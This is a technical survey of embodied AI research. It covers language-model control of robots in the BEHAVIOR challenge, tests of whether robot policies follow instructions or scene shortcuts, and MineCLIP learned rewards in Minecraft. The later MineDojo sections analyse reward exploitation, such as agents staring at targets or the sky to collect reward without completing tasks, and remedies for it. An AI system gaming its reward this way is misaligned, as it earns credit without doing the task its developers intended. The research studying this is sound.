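### Full control after practice

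In the submitted system, Astra controls the robot for the whole episode on 14 of the 100 tasks. It first practises on training versions of each task, where it can save and restore the scene and check which goal conditions hold. It works on one difficult part at a time. If it keeps failing, it compares its movements with those in human demonstrations. When something works, it writes down the exact commands.

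The team then freezes the conversation and notes and starts every test episode from a fresh copy of them. During testing, Astra no longer has the practice tools, only the permitted camera images, depth and body readings. Its weights don't change, so everything it has learned is in its notes and conversation. In the last two days of practice, Astra used only its notes on its first attempt at each new layout, and 8 of these 17 attempts succeeded.

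The controls mattered as much as the practice. Astra missed grasps by centimetres when it estimated positions from the images alone, and measuring them from the depth images fixed this. Long drives made the robot fall, so the team limited its speed to 20 cm per second. Astra also got a report after every movement, including whether the arm had stalled. Larchenko and colleagues say these changes made more difference than the wording of their prompts.

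On the 14 tasks, Astra had an average Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy. The team chose these from 27 tasks that Astra had practised, picking ones where the policy was weak and where either Astra had done better in trials or using it risked little loss in score. The result therefore doesn't show how Astra would do on all 100 tasks.

The team's policy scored 0.10 at installing smoke detectors, where Astra scored 1.0, but this doesn't show that the task is beyond learned policies. A²-MEAS, whose movements come from a learned policy, succeeded in all ten public episodes.

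Astra's episodes took a median of 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars each, compared with about 30 cents for the learned policy. The simulator also pauses while Astra computes its next action, whereas a pan on a real stove would keep heating.

Astra's failures were mostly physical. It struggled with pouring and other fast movements, sometimes placed things imprecisely and occasionally knocked objects over. It could also get stuck in a loop when a task looked finished but wasn't, much as the 2025 policy stopped early in kitchens that looked tidy. Larchenko and colleagues blame most of the failures on too little practice, since the system only started working one or two days before the deadline.

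### Other ways to use a language model

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* tests two less drastic roles for a language model. In the first, the model names the current subtask while a learned policy moves the robot. In the second, the model diagnoses a failure and describes what to change, such as lifting a coffee filter and realigning it. A small trained network then turns the description into adjusted movements, using the object's location and a record of what the robot has already tried.

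The table compares Q-scores for these roles with Astra's. Each row covers a different set of tasks, with some overlap, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Role of the language model | Q-score without it | Q-score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over briefly after a failure (two attachment tasks) | 0 | 0 |
| Names the current subtask (12 tasks) | 0.420 | 0.441 |
| Describes corrections for a trained network (another set of 12 tasks) | 0.531 | 0.611 |
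| Controls the robot throughout, after practice (14 tasks) | 0.108 | 0.639 |

Naming subtasks produced only one more full success in 120 episodes. A policy trained without subtask names did better than either version, with a Q-score of 0.542 on the same tasks. Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step instructions helped, which seems to contradict this result. But their second policy was trained only on separate manipulation steps, and their planner left driving between those steps to the other policy.

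Corrections helped more, raising full successes from 50 to 63 out of 120 episodes, and from 61 to 70 on another 120 episodes of the same tasks. Repeating the instruction to the policy in words gave a Q-score of 0.567. Using the language model's advice to move the hand directly, through a geometric calculation, gave 0.608, almost as high as the trained network's score. The robot apparently benefits most when the advice changes its movement directly. Even with the trained network, the robot fixed the immediate problem in only 55% of the episodes that triggered a correction, and finished the task in 44%.

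Astra also did well on RoboDojo, a separate 42-task evaluation cited in the same report. It ranked above all 40 public robot policies but was again weak at precise and fast movements.

### Why A²-MEAS scored lower on the hidden test

A²-MEAS scored 0.641 on the public episodes and 0.498 on the hidden ones, a drop its developers attribute to a memory limit. In the public runs, a language model with 27 billion parameters diagnosed failures from a remote server. The hidden test required everything to run within 24 GB of graphics memory, so they replaced that model with one of 2 billion parameters. The smaller model was worse at deciding when to intervene and sometimes interrupted the robot unnecessarily.

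The smaller model can explain only part of the 0.144 drop. On the public episodes, the system scored 0.604 with no language model supervising it, and the large model added only 0.037. On the hidden episodes, the small model did not lower the score overall, since the team's separate entry without a supervising model scored slightly less, at 0.495.

Most of the difference must therefore lie in the learned policies or in how the team chose them. The public score of 0.604 came from a collection of specialised policies, and the team used earlier evaluations to choose one for each task. A single policy for all tasks had scored 0.460 in public. The report doesn't specify which version was in the hidden test. If it was the collection, its score fell by about 0.11 on new episodes, which would suggest that the team had fitted its choices too closely to the public episodes. If it was the single policy,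 its score rose slightly, and the apparent drop comes from comparing two different systems. Harder hidden episodes are an unlikely explanation, since He and colleagues' system, which came second in 2026, scored 0.613 on the public episodes and 0.615 on the hidden ones.

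## Tabletop tests of whether robot policies follow the instruction

BEHAVIOR can't show whether a policy is following the instruction or responding to cues in the scene, because both nearly always lead to the same behavior. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) tested policies on the same tasks used in training. The winning policy, by Larchenko and colleagues, received task codes instead of instructions, so the example of the chicken on the shoe rack isn't evidence of how well it understands language.

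Tabletop experiments can test whether a policy responds to the instruction or only to the scene. Researchers put a robot arm in a familiar scene and give it an instruction that was never paired with that scene in training. The results are relevant to BEHAVIOR because both leading 2025 entries started from π0.5, as He et al. note, and most of the tabletop tests include that model or its predecessor, π0.

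### Swapping the camera views

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. In ten of them, the robot puts a bowl on a red plate, and the tasks differ only in where the bowl starts, such as in a drawer or on a shelf. The instruction names that place. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, turned these tasks into a counterfactual test, which breaks a link that held throughout training. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, ran it as follows:

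1. They divided the ten tasks into a left-view group and a right-view group, with five tasks in each.
2. In training, the left-view tasks appeared only from camera angles of 10° to 25°, and the right-view tasks only from 55° to 70°.
3. In the test, they swapped the views, so the left-view tasks appeared from 70° and the right-view tasks from 10°.

Training covered every instruction and both test angles, but never in these combinations. If the policy relies on the camera angle to identify the task, it will attempt a task from the wrong group.

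Out-of-distribution success is the share of swapped episodes in which the robot completes the instructed task. Shortcut degree measures how often it attempts a task that belongs to the camera view instead. Xing and colleagues had people watch a video of every trial, score it and average the scores:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

Here s is 1 if the robot clearly attempts the task that goes with the view and 0 if it attempts the instructed task, even unsuccessfully. It is 0.5 if the behavior is unclear, for example if the hand goes to a point between the two places. A robot that reaches for the right bowl and drops it scores 0 on both s and success, but success alone can't distinguish this failure from a shortcut.

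Kim and colleagues' basic model never completed the instructed task after the swap, and its shortcut degree was 0.73. An unfamiliar camera angle can't explain this failure, because the model succeeded more often from a halfway angle it had never seen (22%) than from a familiar angle paired with the wrong tasks.

Their remedy, Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead (DILL), changes what the policy has to learn. They first trained two networks on robot videos after altering the camera angle, background, lighting or image quality. The content network learned to give the same output for one clip in two different styles. The appearance network learned to give the same output for different clips in the same style. The policy then trained on three objectives at once:

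$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{action}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{future}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{separate}}$$

The first term penalises departures from the demonstrator's actions. The second penalises errors in predicting the content network's output for the next few images. The third penalises overlap between the policy's summary of the current image and the appearance network's output. The λ values set each term's weight.

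| Policy | Success, trained views | Success, halfway view | Success, swapped views | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 68% | 22% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Basic model, also trained on the altered videos | 82% | 10% | 2% | 0.69 |
| Predicts the future without separating appearance | 76% | 24% | 0% | 0.65 |
| Separates appearance without predicting the future | 50% | 62% | 62% | 0.03 |
| DILL | 66% | 62% | 58% | 0.05 |

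Separating appearance from content removed the shortcut. Despite the method's name, predicting the future did not remove it and mainly helped the policy keep its performance on the trained views. The altered videos alone raised success on the trained views but barely improved it on the swapped ones.

A high score on this test doesn't prove that a policy follows the instruction. Xing and colleagues removed a second bowl from the original scenes, so a policy could succeed by finding the only bowl, without using the instruction. Kim and colleagues' test on a real arm is stricter. The robot had to point to a cup or place a die, and the instruction named a red or a blue target. In training, red targets appeared only with the left camera and blue ones only with the right. When the cameras were swapped, the basic model succeeded 29.7% of the time, with a shortcut degree of 0.47, while DILL succeeded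 80.2% of the time and never took the shortcut.

### When "red" means "move down"

A policy can also respond to an instruction and still get its meaning wrong. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a simulated benchmark, BeTTER, that recombines words and positions. In one task, the robot must grasp one of two objects, identified in the instruction by position (top or bottom) or colour (red or blue). The word "red" went with a downward movement in training, but the red object was at the top in the test. The objects, positions and movements were familiar, and guessing would be right half the time.

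| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

A policy that ignored the colour word and always grasped something would average 50% across "red" and "blue", whichever object it preferred. GR00T scored 5%, so it must have used the word, but as a signal for which way to move. Being-H0.5 mostly reached for the upper object whatever the instruction.

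π0.5 often stopped early. The researchers suggest that the word "red" called for a downward movement while the sight of the red object called for an upward one. π0.5 produces continuous movements by gradually refining random noise, and they think the opposing signals may cancel out, leaving a speed close to zero. The robot would then stand still until the randomness happened to tip it one way.

This is a hypothesis. The signals need not cancel, because a model of this kind can also represent two options and pick one at random. Researchers could check by freezing the scene and sampling many movements from different noise. Nearly all the movements should be tiny if the signals cancel, whereas some should go up and others down if the policy is choosing between two options.

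A test with π0.5 on a real arm fits the idea of conflicting cues. The robot had learned to put a lemon and then a mangosteen in a basket. When the lemon started in the basket, the robot tended to freeze. The lemon's position matched a half-finished task, but the arm was still in its starting position. When there was no lemon, the robot packed the mangosteen without trouble. The arm started in the same position in both cases, so the sight of the lemon in the basket seems to have mattered. The researchers describe these outcomes but give no counts.

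The models also did poorly on new sequences. They had learned to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. When instructed to pack fries and then a drink, they tended to reach for the burger. Success rates were 5% for π0.5, 15% for GR00T and 0% for Being-H0.5.

These weaknesses do not show up on standard tests. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, π0.5 succeeded 96.9% of the time, and a model trained without robot pretraining succeeded 97.4% of the time. In CALVIN, a simulated test with unfamiliar surroundings, the latter model completed an average of 3.67 out of five consecutive tasks, compared with 4.09 for a version pretrained on robot, image and text data.

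### How datasets create misleading links

Researchers deliberately built the links in these tests, but large robot datasets contain similar ones. Xing and colleagues studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many projects. In simulation, they told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one project. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task found only in another project's data.

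The paper identifies two causes: each project recorded few kinds of scene, and the projects had little in common. Of 182,158 distinct task instructions, only 165 appeared in more than one project's data. The scenery in an image can therefore indicate which project it came from, and so which tasks are likely.

Xing and colleagues express this with mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let u be the task and v the view, and suppose two equally large datasets share no tasks and no views. If tasks and views are independent within each dataset, the normalised mutual information between them is

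$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and C is the sum of four entropies, those of the tasks and the views in each dataset. With one task and one view per dataset, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the view completely determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common views in each, C is 8 and the result is one-third.

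This makes variety look more protective than it is, because the mutual information stays at exactly one bit while the total it is divided by grows. A policy can still tell from the view which dataset an episode belongs to, which rules out half the tasks. Kim and colleagues' basic model took the shortcut even with five tasks in each group.

A second formula gives an upper limit on the link when the datasets overlap, and the limit falls to zero once both contain the same tasks and views. Overlap does help, but a link can remain if the tasks and views appear in different proportions in each dataset. Suppose one laboratory records task A in 90% of its episodes and, independently, uses the left camera in 90%, while another laboratory does each in only 10%. Every combination occurs in both datasets. But if the datasets are the same size, 82% of the left-camera episodes in the pooled data show task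 A, so the camera still predicts the task well.

The experiments support the general argument. On the LIBERO tasks, Xing and colleagues varied the range of views in each group, the distance between the two ranges, and the number and layout of bowl positions. Wider ranges and smaller gaps between them reduced shortcuts in all three policies tested, including π0. The policies stopped taking the shortcut before they became any good at the instructed task. Adding bowl positions helped the two policies that took instructions as input but not the one that used images alone.

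More varied training images can also make a policy perform worse. When the researchers increased the number of views from two to ten but gave every task its own view, each view identified a single task, and the success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, fell to zero.

The researchers fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all recorded from the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, all recorded from the right. Both bags were always on the table, so only the instruction specified which one to pick up. With the cameras swapped, π0 succeeded in 20% of trials and had a shortcut degree of 0.6. After they added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras, success rose to 75% and the shortcut disappeared.

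The new demonstrations never showed either bag from the other bag's camera. But each view now went with two different instructions, so the policy could no longer predict the action from the view alone. Success on the swapped pairings rose from 4 to 15 out of 20 trials, ten for each pairing, which is unlikely to be chance. Xing and colleagues report no comparison with extra demonstrations of the two original bags, which would have separated the effect of the link from the effect of more training data.

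### More data, or different data?

Recording demonstrations is expensive, so Xing and colleagues also altered existing images. Generating each image from the other camera's angle raised success with the two bags from 20% to 55%. In another real-robot test, swapping objects between scenes lowered the shortcut degree from 0.8 to 0.25. Each change broke the link that the test then examined, so the results don't show that the policy would ignore a cue that nobody had anticipated.

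Adding more demonstrations of the same kind helps much less. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 to make a real robot put a named object in a named container, and tested it on 50 fixed layouts. Doubling the demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 raised the success rate only from 42% to 48%. In separate trials, an object near the wrist camera drew the robot's hand away from its target 68% of the time with 500 demonstrations and 66% with 1,000.

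Removing the wrist camera, the source of the cue, gave worse results. The nearby object distracted the robot in only 12% of trials, but overall success fell to 26%. When the instruction named the nearby object, the robot picked it in 48% of trials, down from 88%.

Liu and colleagues instead made three changes to the training data, replacing part of each batch so that the amount of training stayed the same:

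- They inserted distracting objects into the wrist-camera images, away from the hand's path, and kept the recorded actions.
- They wrote more detailed instructions that specified the movement, the object and its position.
- They added segments of random and failed movements, with labels describing what the robot actually did.

Together, these changes doubled success to 84%, but each mainly reduced one type of failure. The inserted objects cut distractions from 68% to 36% but barely changed how often the robot lifted its hand after closing the gripper on nothing, which fell from 82% to 80% of trials. The extra movement segments cut these empty lifts from 82% to 44% but left distractions at 64%.

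The full method also helped outside the original task. In RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark with 50 two-armed tasks, policies trained only in tidy scenes succeeded 58.2% of the time when tested with new clutter, lighting and instruction wording, up from 46.0%. Liu and colleagues point out that relabelled failures can't teach a robot to recover. Someone still has to record what to do after an empty grasp, which BEHAVIOR's demonstrations also lacked.

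### Making the cue harder to use

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, kept the training data and changed the objective. During training, a small classifier tries to identify the task from the policy's processed images, and the layers that process the images learn to make it fail. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{action}} + w\,L_{\text{task}}$$

where the second term is the classifier's error and w is its weight. The classifier learns to reduce this error, while the image layers receive the opposite signal and learn to increase it.

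Gerigk and colleagues call this "task scrubbing", although a new classifier could still identify the task from the images after training. Their explanation is that the visual signal keeps changing during training, which makes the instruction more dependable.

Each test had two tasks. The shortcut rate is the percentage of swapped episodes in which the robot attempts the task that goes with the visual cue. The table gives percentages before and after scrubbing. SmolVLA is a much smaller model than π0.

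| Model and misleading cue | Success, trained pairings | Success, swapped pairings | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, camera view | 62 → 74 | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 |
| π0, camera view | 70 → 69 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 |
| π0.5, camera view | 66 → 45 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 |
| π0, background colour | 94 → 85 | 0 → 62 | 100 → 0 |
| π0.5, background colour | 97 → 57 | 0 → 39 | 100 → 39 |

π0.5 benefited least and lost the most on the trained pairings. With the camera cue, scrubbing worked in two of three training runs, and in the third the robot still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. SmolVLA shows why a low shortcut rate isn't enough. Before scrubbing, it never attempted the wrong task after the swap, but it completed the right one only 10% of the time.

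Differences between models also show that the dataset isn't the only cause. SmolVLA never took the shortcut with the background cue, while the same model without robot pretraining always did. Penalising attention to the images is a more direct remedy, but it left π0.5 with a shortcut rate of 79% on the camera test.

On a real robot, the cue was the colour of a cup, with or without a towel in the background, and scrubbing again raised success. The method works on several cues, but Gerigk and colleagues trained a new policy for each one and didn't test whether a policy scrubbed for one cue resists another. They also chose w for the simulated tests based on success on the swapped pairings, which an engineer can't do without knowing which cue is misleading.

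DILL was tested more broadly on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the LIBERO tasks in seven ways. It averaged 69.1% success across changes to the camera, lighting, background and image noise, compared with 38.2% for the basic model trained on the same altered videos. But when the wording of the instructions changed, DILL's success fell from 81.6% to 2.9%. OpenVLA-OFT, an earlier VLA, still succeeded 70.5% of the time with changed wording, but only 10.4% of the time after camera changes. DILL may have learned to follow the exact sentences in its training data without learning much about what they mean.

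### From two objects to a whole kitchen

These tests show that policies from the π family can ignore an instruction when the scene predicts the task perfectly. They don't show how often this happens in household data, where many chores can share one kitchen and the scene predicts the task less reliably. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't determined which cues policies learn from a large mixed dataset.

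Varied pretraining does not guarantee that a policy will avoid shortcuts. The company Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on carefully varied data, largely without Open X-Embodiment, but the model took the shortcut every time after fine-tuning on two linked tasks. The BEHAVIOR teams also fine-tuned π0.5 on a limited set of demonstrations.

The remedies might also teach a policy to ignore cues that a household robot needs. Kim and colleagues note that a background pattern that is misleading in one setting can be relevant in another. In a kitchen, the state of the room often shows which step comes next, and a policy that learned to disregard it could more easily lose track of which step it is on. Gerigk and colleagues couldn't observe this because none of their tests had more than two tasks.

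Most tabletop episodes also involve a single choice made within seconds, so these tests wouldn't detect a robot that starts the right chore but switches to another one five minutes later.

A household version of the test could put the objects for two chores in one kitchen and give the robot each task code in turn. Researchers would score which object the robot picks up first, the way Xing and colleagues scored their videos. Repeating the test from a saved point halfway through a chore would show whether the code still controls the robot's behavior at that point.

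## MineDojo: agents trained on a learned reward

Unlike the tabletop policies, which learned by copying demonstrations, MineDojo's first agents learned by trial and error. Much of their reward came from MineCLIP's score for how well their recent video matched the instruction. This reward encourages an agent to attend to the instruction, but the agent may also learn to produce video that matches the words without doing the task.

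### Why MineDojo needs a learned reward

On programmatic tasks, a reward for success alone teaches little if the agent almost never succeeds by accident. Researchers therefore often write a dense reward, which also pays for partial progress. For milking a cow, Fan and colleagues used

$$r_t = 10\,\max(d_{t-1} - d_t,\ 0) + 200\,m_t$$

where d is the closest the agent has come to the cow so far in the episode, and m is 1 when it gets the milk. The agent earns nothing for standing still or for covering the same ground twice.

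This reward relies on exact distances from the simulator and fits only one kind of task. Hunting a cow needs a different formula, with 5 points for each valid hit. Fan and colleagues wrote dense rewards for only a few of the programmatic tasks because each takes so much work. The creative task "Find an ocean" doesn't even have a check for success, because the simulator has no list of ocean locations and searching the whole world block by block would take too long.

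### How MineCLIP turns video into reward

1. **Collecting examples.** From 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, Fan and colleagues sampled 640,000 clips of up to 16 seconds in which the narrator mentions a Minecraft object or creature. They paired each clip with the words spoken at the time.
2. **Learning to match.** One network turns 16 frames of a clip into a vector, and another does the same for the words. Training makes the vectors of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar.
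3. **Scoring the agent.** During play, MineCLIP compares the agent's last 16 frames with the instruction and with other prompts, such as "hunt a sheep" when the instruction is "milk a cow". It converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. **Paying the agent.** At every step, the agent receives

$$r = \max\left(P - \frac{1}{N},\ 0\right)$$

where P is the probability of the instruction and N is the number of prompts. Subtracting 1/N removes the credit that a random guess would get. *RL-GPT* (2024), for example, compares the instruction with 31 other prompts, so a clip with a probability of 0.60 earns about 0.57. This correction matters a great deal. Without it, success at hunting a cow fell from 83.5% to zero.

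MineCLIP has two versions. One averages the 16 frames and so ignores their order. The other can take the order into account and usually gives a better reward.

The score also depends on how the video looks. Early in training, an agent jerks the camera around in a way human players seldom do, and Fan and colleagues found that this made the score much less reliable, so they added a penalty for abrupt changes in the policy's choice of actions.

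### The first experiments

Fan and colleagues tested the reward on eight programmatic and four creative tasks, training one agent for each group of four. On the programmatic tasks, the MineCLIP agents also received a reward for success. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs with 200 test episodes each. "Generic CLIP" is the original image-and-text model, which was not trained on Minecraft videos.

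| Task | MineCLIP | Hand-written reward | Success reward only | Generic CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 87.5 | 47.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
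| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

MineCLIP clearly helped, since agents trained with only the success reward almost never completed the animal tasks. It's less clear that it worked as well as a hand-written reward. Across the eight tasks, agents averaged 37% success with MineCLIP and 45% with the hand-written reward. Fan and colleagues call the two comparable because a statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.40), but with so few tasks and such variable results, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

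The last column shows that a learned reward can worsen performance. Agents beat the spider nearly half the time with only the success reward, but never with generic CLIP. Fan and colleagues suspect that CLIP gave misleading signals because Minecraft's blocky creatures look so unlike real animals.

MineDojo also reports tests of trained agents in 27 combinations of unfamiliar terrain, weather and lighting. The success rate stayed at about 65% for milking a cow, but fell from 83.5% to 55.9% for hunting a cow, from 80.5% to 62.1% for fighting a spider and from 47.3% to 39.9% for fighting a zombie. Agents that used generic CLIP to process images lost more. Their success rate at milking, for example, fell from 90.0% to 29.2%. Those agents had learned by imitation, though, so the training method may explain part of the difference. These tests show how well the policy performs in new scenery, but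 they reveal little about the reward, which is not used after training.

### When the reward is also the judge

For the four creative tasks, Fan and colleagues used MineCLIP both as the only source of reward and to judge which episodes had succeeded. They averaged its score over each episode and counted the episode as a success if the average was above a threshold.

MineDojo compared this judge's verdicts with human judgments on 100 successful and 100 failed episodes of each task. It scored the judge by F1, which combines the share of claimed successes that are real with the share of real successes that the judge finds, and has a maximum of 100.

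| Task | Success of MineCLIP agents, judged by MineCLIP | MineCLIP's F1 | Success of generic CLIP agents, judged by MineCLIP | Generic CLIP's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a Nether portal | 37.4% | 98.7 | 26.3% | 48.7 |
| Find an ocean | 33.4% | 100.0 | 9.9% | 98.4 |
| Dig a hole | 91.6% | 99.4 | 0.0% | 80.6 |
| Lay carpet | 97.6% | 97.4 | 0.0% | 54.1 |

MineCLIP's judgments matched people's almost perfectly, but that agreement may not hold for agents trained on its score. Training gives these agents many chances to find behavior that MineCLIP scores too highly, and Fan and colleagues don't specify whether the 200 episodes included any from such agents. The portal task, for example, requires the agent to go through the portal, but an agent that stood looking at it for most of the episode might still get a high average score.

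Fan and colleagues used the order-sensitive version as the judge. It rated agents trained with the averaging version higher at finding portals, at 89.8%, so its ratings did not simply favor agents trained on its own score. But both versions learned from the same videos and probably make many of the same mistakes.

Generic CLIP recognised successful ocean searches almost as well as MineCLIP, yet agents trained on it seldom found an ocean. A model can therefore be good at recognising success but provide a poor reward for training, because a reward must distinguish slightly better steps from slightly worse ones as well as separate finished episodes into successes and failures.

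MineCLIP identified success less reliably on more complicated tasks. On YouTube clips, its F1 score was 91.4 for building a fence but only 63.7 for building a house. If successes and failures were equally common, labeling every clip a success would score 66.7.

A later test was circular in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) trained agents to dig holes, using either MineCLIP or their own model as the reward, then compared the agents by their MineCLIP scores. The agent trained on MineCLIP scored higher, as one would expect whether or not it dug better holes.

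### Paid to stare

Fan and colleagues noticed one way in which the score parts from the task. When the target was something that stays put, such as a portal, an agent paid the raw probability could learn to stare at it without moving closer. Their remedy was to pay for the change in probability between steps. Over an episode of T steps, these payments add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (P_t - P_{t-1}) = P_T - P_0$$

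so the agent can earn at most 1 in total, however long it stares. They used this version for the creative tasks. It worked badly for animals, where success at milking was 7.6%, compared with 64.5% for the standard reward.

Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, used a different safeguard for DECKARD, an agent that collects and crafts items. It received 1 for obtaining the target item, plus a shaping reward of

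$$r = 0.005 \times \max(0,\ \bar{s} - 21)$$

where s̄ is MineCLIP's matching score, averaged over 50 steps. The agent received this shaping reward only when the score reached a new maximum for the episode.

A hypothetical agent shows why such a rule could matter. Suppose it finds a view with a steady score of 25 and holds it for a whole episode of 1,000 steps. Without the rule, it would earn 0.02 per step, or

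$$0.02 \times 1{,}000 = 20$$

which is twenty times the reward for the item. DECKARD's training discounts future rewards by 0.1% per step, but even then the view would be worth about 12.6. Since getting the item ends the episode, the agent would do best to keep admiring the view and collect the item only at the last moment.

Under the rule, the agent soon stops receiving reward for staring. If the score jumped from 21 to 25 and stayed there, the 50-step average would climb for 50 steps and then level off. Assuming the rule applies to this average, the agent would receive a reward of about 0.51 over the climb and none afterwards, so the reward for the item would be roughly twice the reward for the view.

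This calculation is only an illustration. Nottingham and colleagues don't report an agent that behaved this way, and they give no reason for the rule. They may have added it as a precaution, or because they found it made training more stable.

The rule resembles hand-written rewards given only for getting closer than before. *RL-GPT* adds such a reward to MineCLIP's in combat tasks. For mining, where the agent has to stay next to a block for several steps, it rewards staying close instead.

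### Exploited or just uninformative?

An agent exploits a reward when it learns behavior that scores well without completing the task. An uninformative reward gives the agent no useful direction, so the agent wanders or never improves. Both problems lead to low success rates, so the success rate alone can't distinguish them.

The clearest report of exploitation comes from a chicken-hunting task. Jiang and colleagues found that agents trained on the released version of MineCLIP tended to keep looking at the sky and never caught a chicken. The researchers infer that the sky earned a high score, and they attribute this to YouTube narration that doesn't match what is on the screen. When they trained the same kind of model on cleaner data, the agents' success rate rose from zero to 15.3%. This supports their explanation, although they don't report how much reward the sky earned.

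Looking at the sky was still not the best policy under this reward. A successful hunt earned 100, while MineCLIP gave at most 0.1 per step. With future rewards discounted by 1% per step, even a perfect MineCLIP score forever would be worth only about 10. Killing the chicken would always have earned the agent more, but it took several hits on an animal that runs away, while looking at the sky was rewarded immediately. The MineCLIP reward probably reinforced a habit that kept the agent from discovering the larger reward. In the DECKARD illustration, by contrast, staring would earn more reward.

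In *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Lu (2024) report a less clear-cut case, in which agents trained on the MineCLIP reward tend to stare at the target from a distance. They say the reward doesn't depend on distance, and show one episode in which it fails to rise steadily as the agent approaches a cow. The agent is exploiting MineCLIP in that it gets rewarded for looking, but the reward also gives it no signal that getting closer is better.

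Other failures suggest only that the reward gave the agent too little information. *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction* (2023) attributes the poor results of Fan and colleagues' method on three tasks to a reward that doesn't consistently rise as the agent approaches its target. The paper doesn't describe the agent collecting that reward in some other way.

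Researchers could distinguish reward exploitation from an uninformative reward by recording both the MineCLIP score and real success throughout training. If the score rose while success stayed flat, the agent would be exploiting the reward, but if neither improved, the reward would probably be uninformative. The programmatic tasks suit this comparison well because their success checks don't depend on MineCLIP.

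### Making the score depend on distance

Jiang and colleagues mainly criticize MineCLIP for giving a similarly high reward whenever the target is in view. Their model, CLIP4MC, uses the target's size in the image as a rough measure of progress, since an animal looks bigger as the agent approaches.

They built this into training by sometimes treating a matching clip as a mismatch when the target looked small. The probability of such a swap was

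$$p = 0.5 \times \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{a}{0.02}\right)$$

where a is the fraction of the image that the target covers. A cow covering 1% of the image has a 25% chance of being swapped, and one covering 2% or more is never swapped. The model therefore learns to give lower scores to distant targets.

The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over four training runs.

| Task | Released MineCLIP | Same design, cleaner data | CLIP4MC |
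|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.1 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| Fight a zombie | 57.4 | 63.6 | 70.4 |
| Hunt a cow | 11.6 | 17.3 | 39.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5 | 14.1 | 30.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0 | 15.3 | 26.1 |

CLIP4MC helped most with hunting, where the agent has to keep chasing its target. Milking takes a single action once the agent is close, and zombies come to the agent.

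Jiang and colleagues' agents, trained with the released MineCLIP reward, succeeded at hunting a cow 11.6% of the time, far below the 83.5% that Fan and colleagues reported. Fan and colleagues also trained their agents to imitate the agents' own best episodes, which Jiang and colleagues did not do. The task settings may also have differed, so a success rate for "MineCLIP" reflects the training recipe as much as the reward.

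Jiang and colleagues also measured the correlation between each reward and the cow's apparent size over 5,000 steps. It was 0.81 for CLIP4MC and 0.62 for the released MineCLIP. The MineCLIP result seems to conflict with Jiang and Lu's claim that its reward doesn't depend on distance, though both could be right if the score jumps when a cow comes into view and then changes little as the agent approaches.

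Jiang and Lu replaced the score with a "focal" reward. They modified MineCLIP to estimate how likely each patch of the image is to show the target, then gave more weight to patches near the centre. The reward is highest when the target is large and in the middle of the view, where it needs to be for the agent to interact with it.

Both repairs still reward an agent for just standing next to a cow. Getting stuck there is much better than getting stuck on a distant hill, because a random swing of the sword may hit the cow. But size doesn't measure progress in digging a hole, since there is no hole to approach until the agent has dug one.

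### What newer agents do with MineCLIP

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-World Reinforcement Learning over Long Short-Term Imagination*, kept MineCLIP's reward and added a second reward based on it. Their agent, LS-Imagine, takes a single image and zooms in on each of 81 regions, producing short fake videos of walking towards them. MineCLIP's scores for these videos form a map of promising directions. A smaller network then learns to produce such maps quickly. Like the focal reward, the extra reward is highest when the promising region is in the centre of the view.

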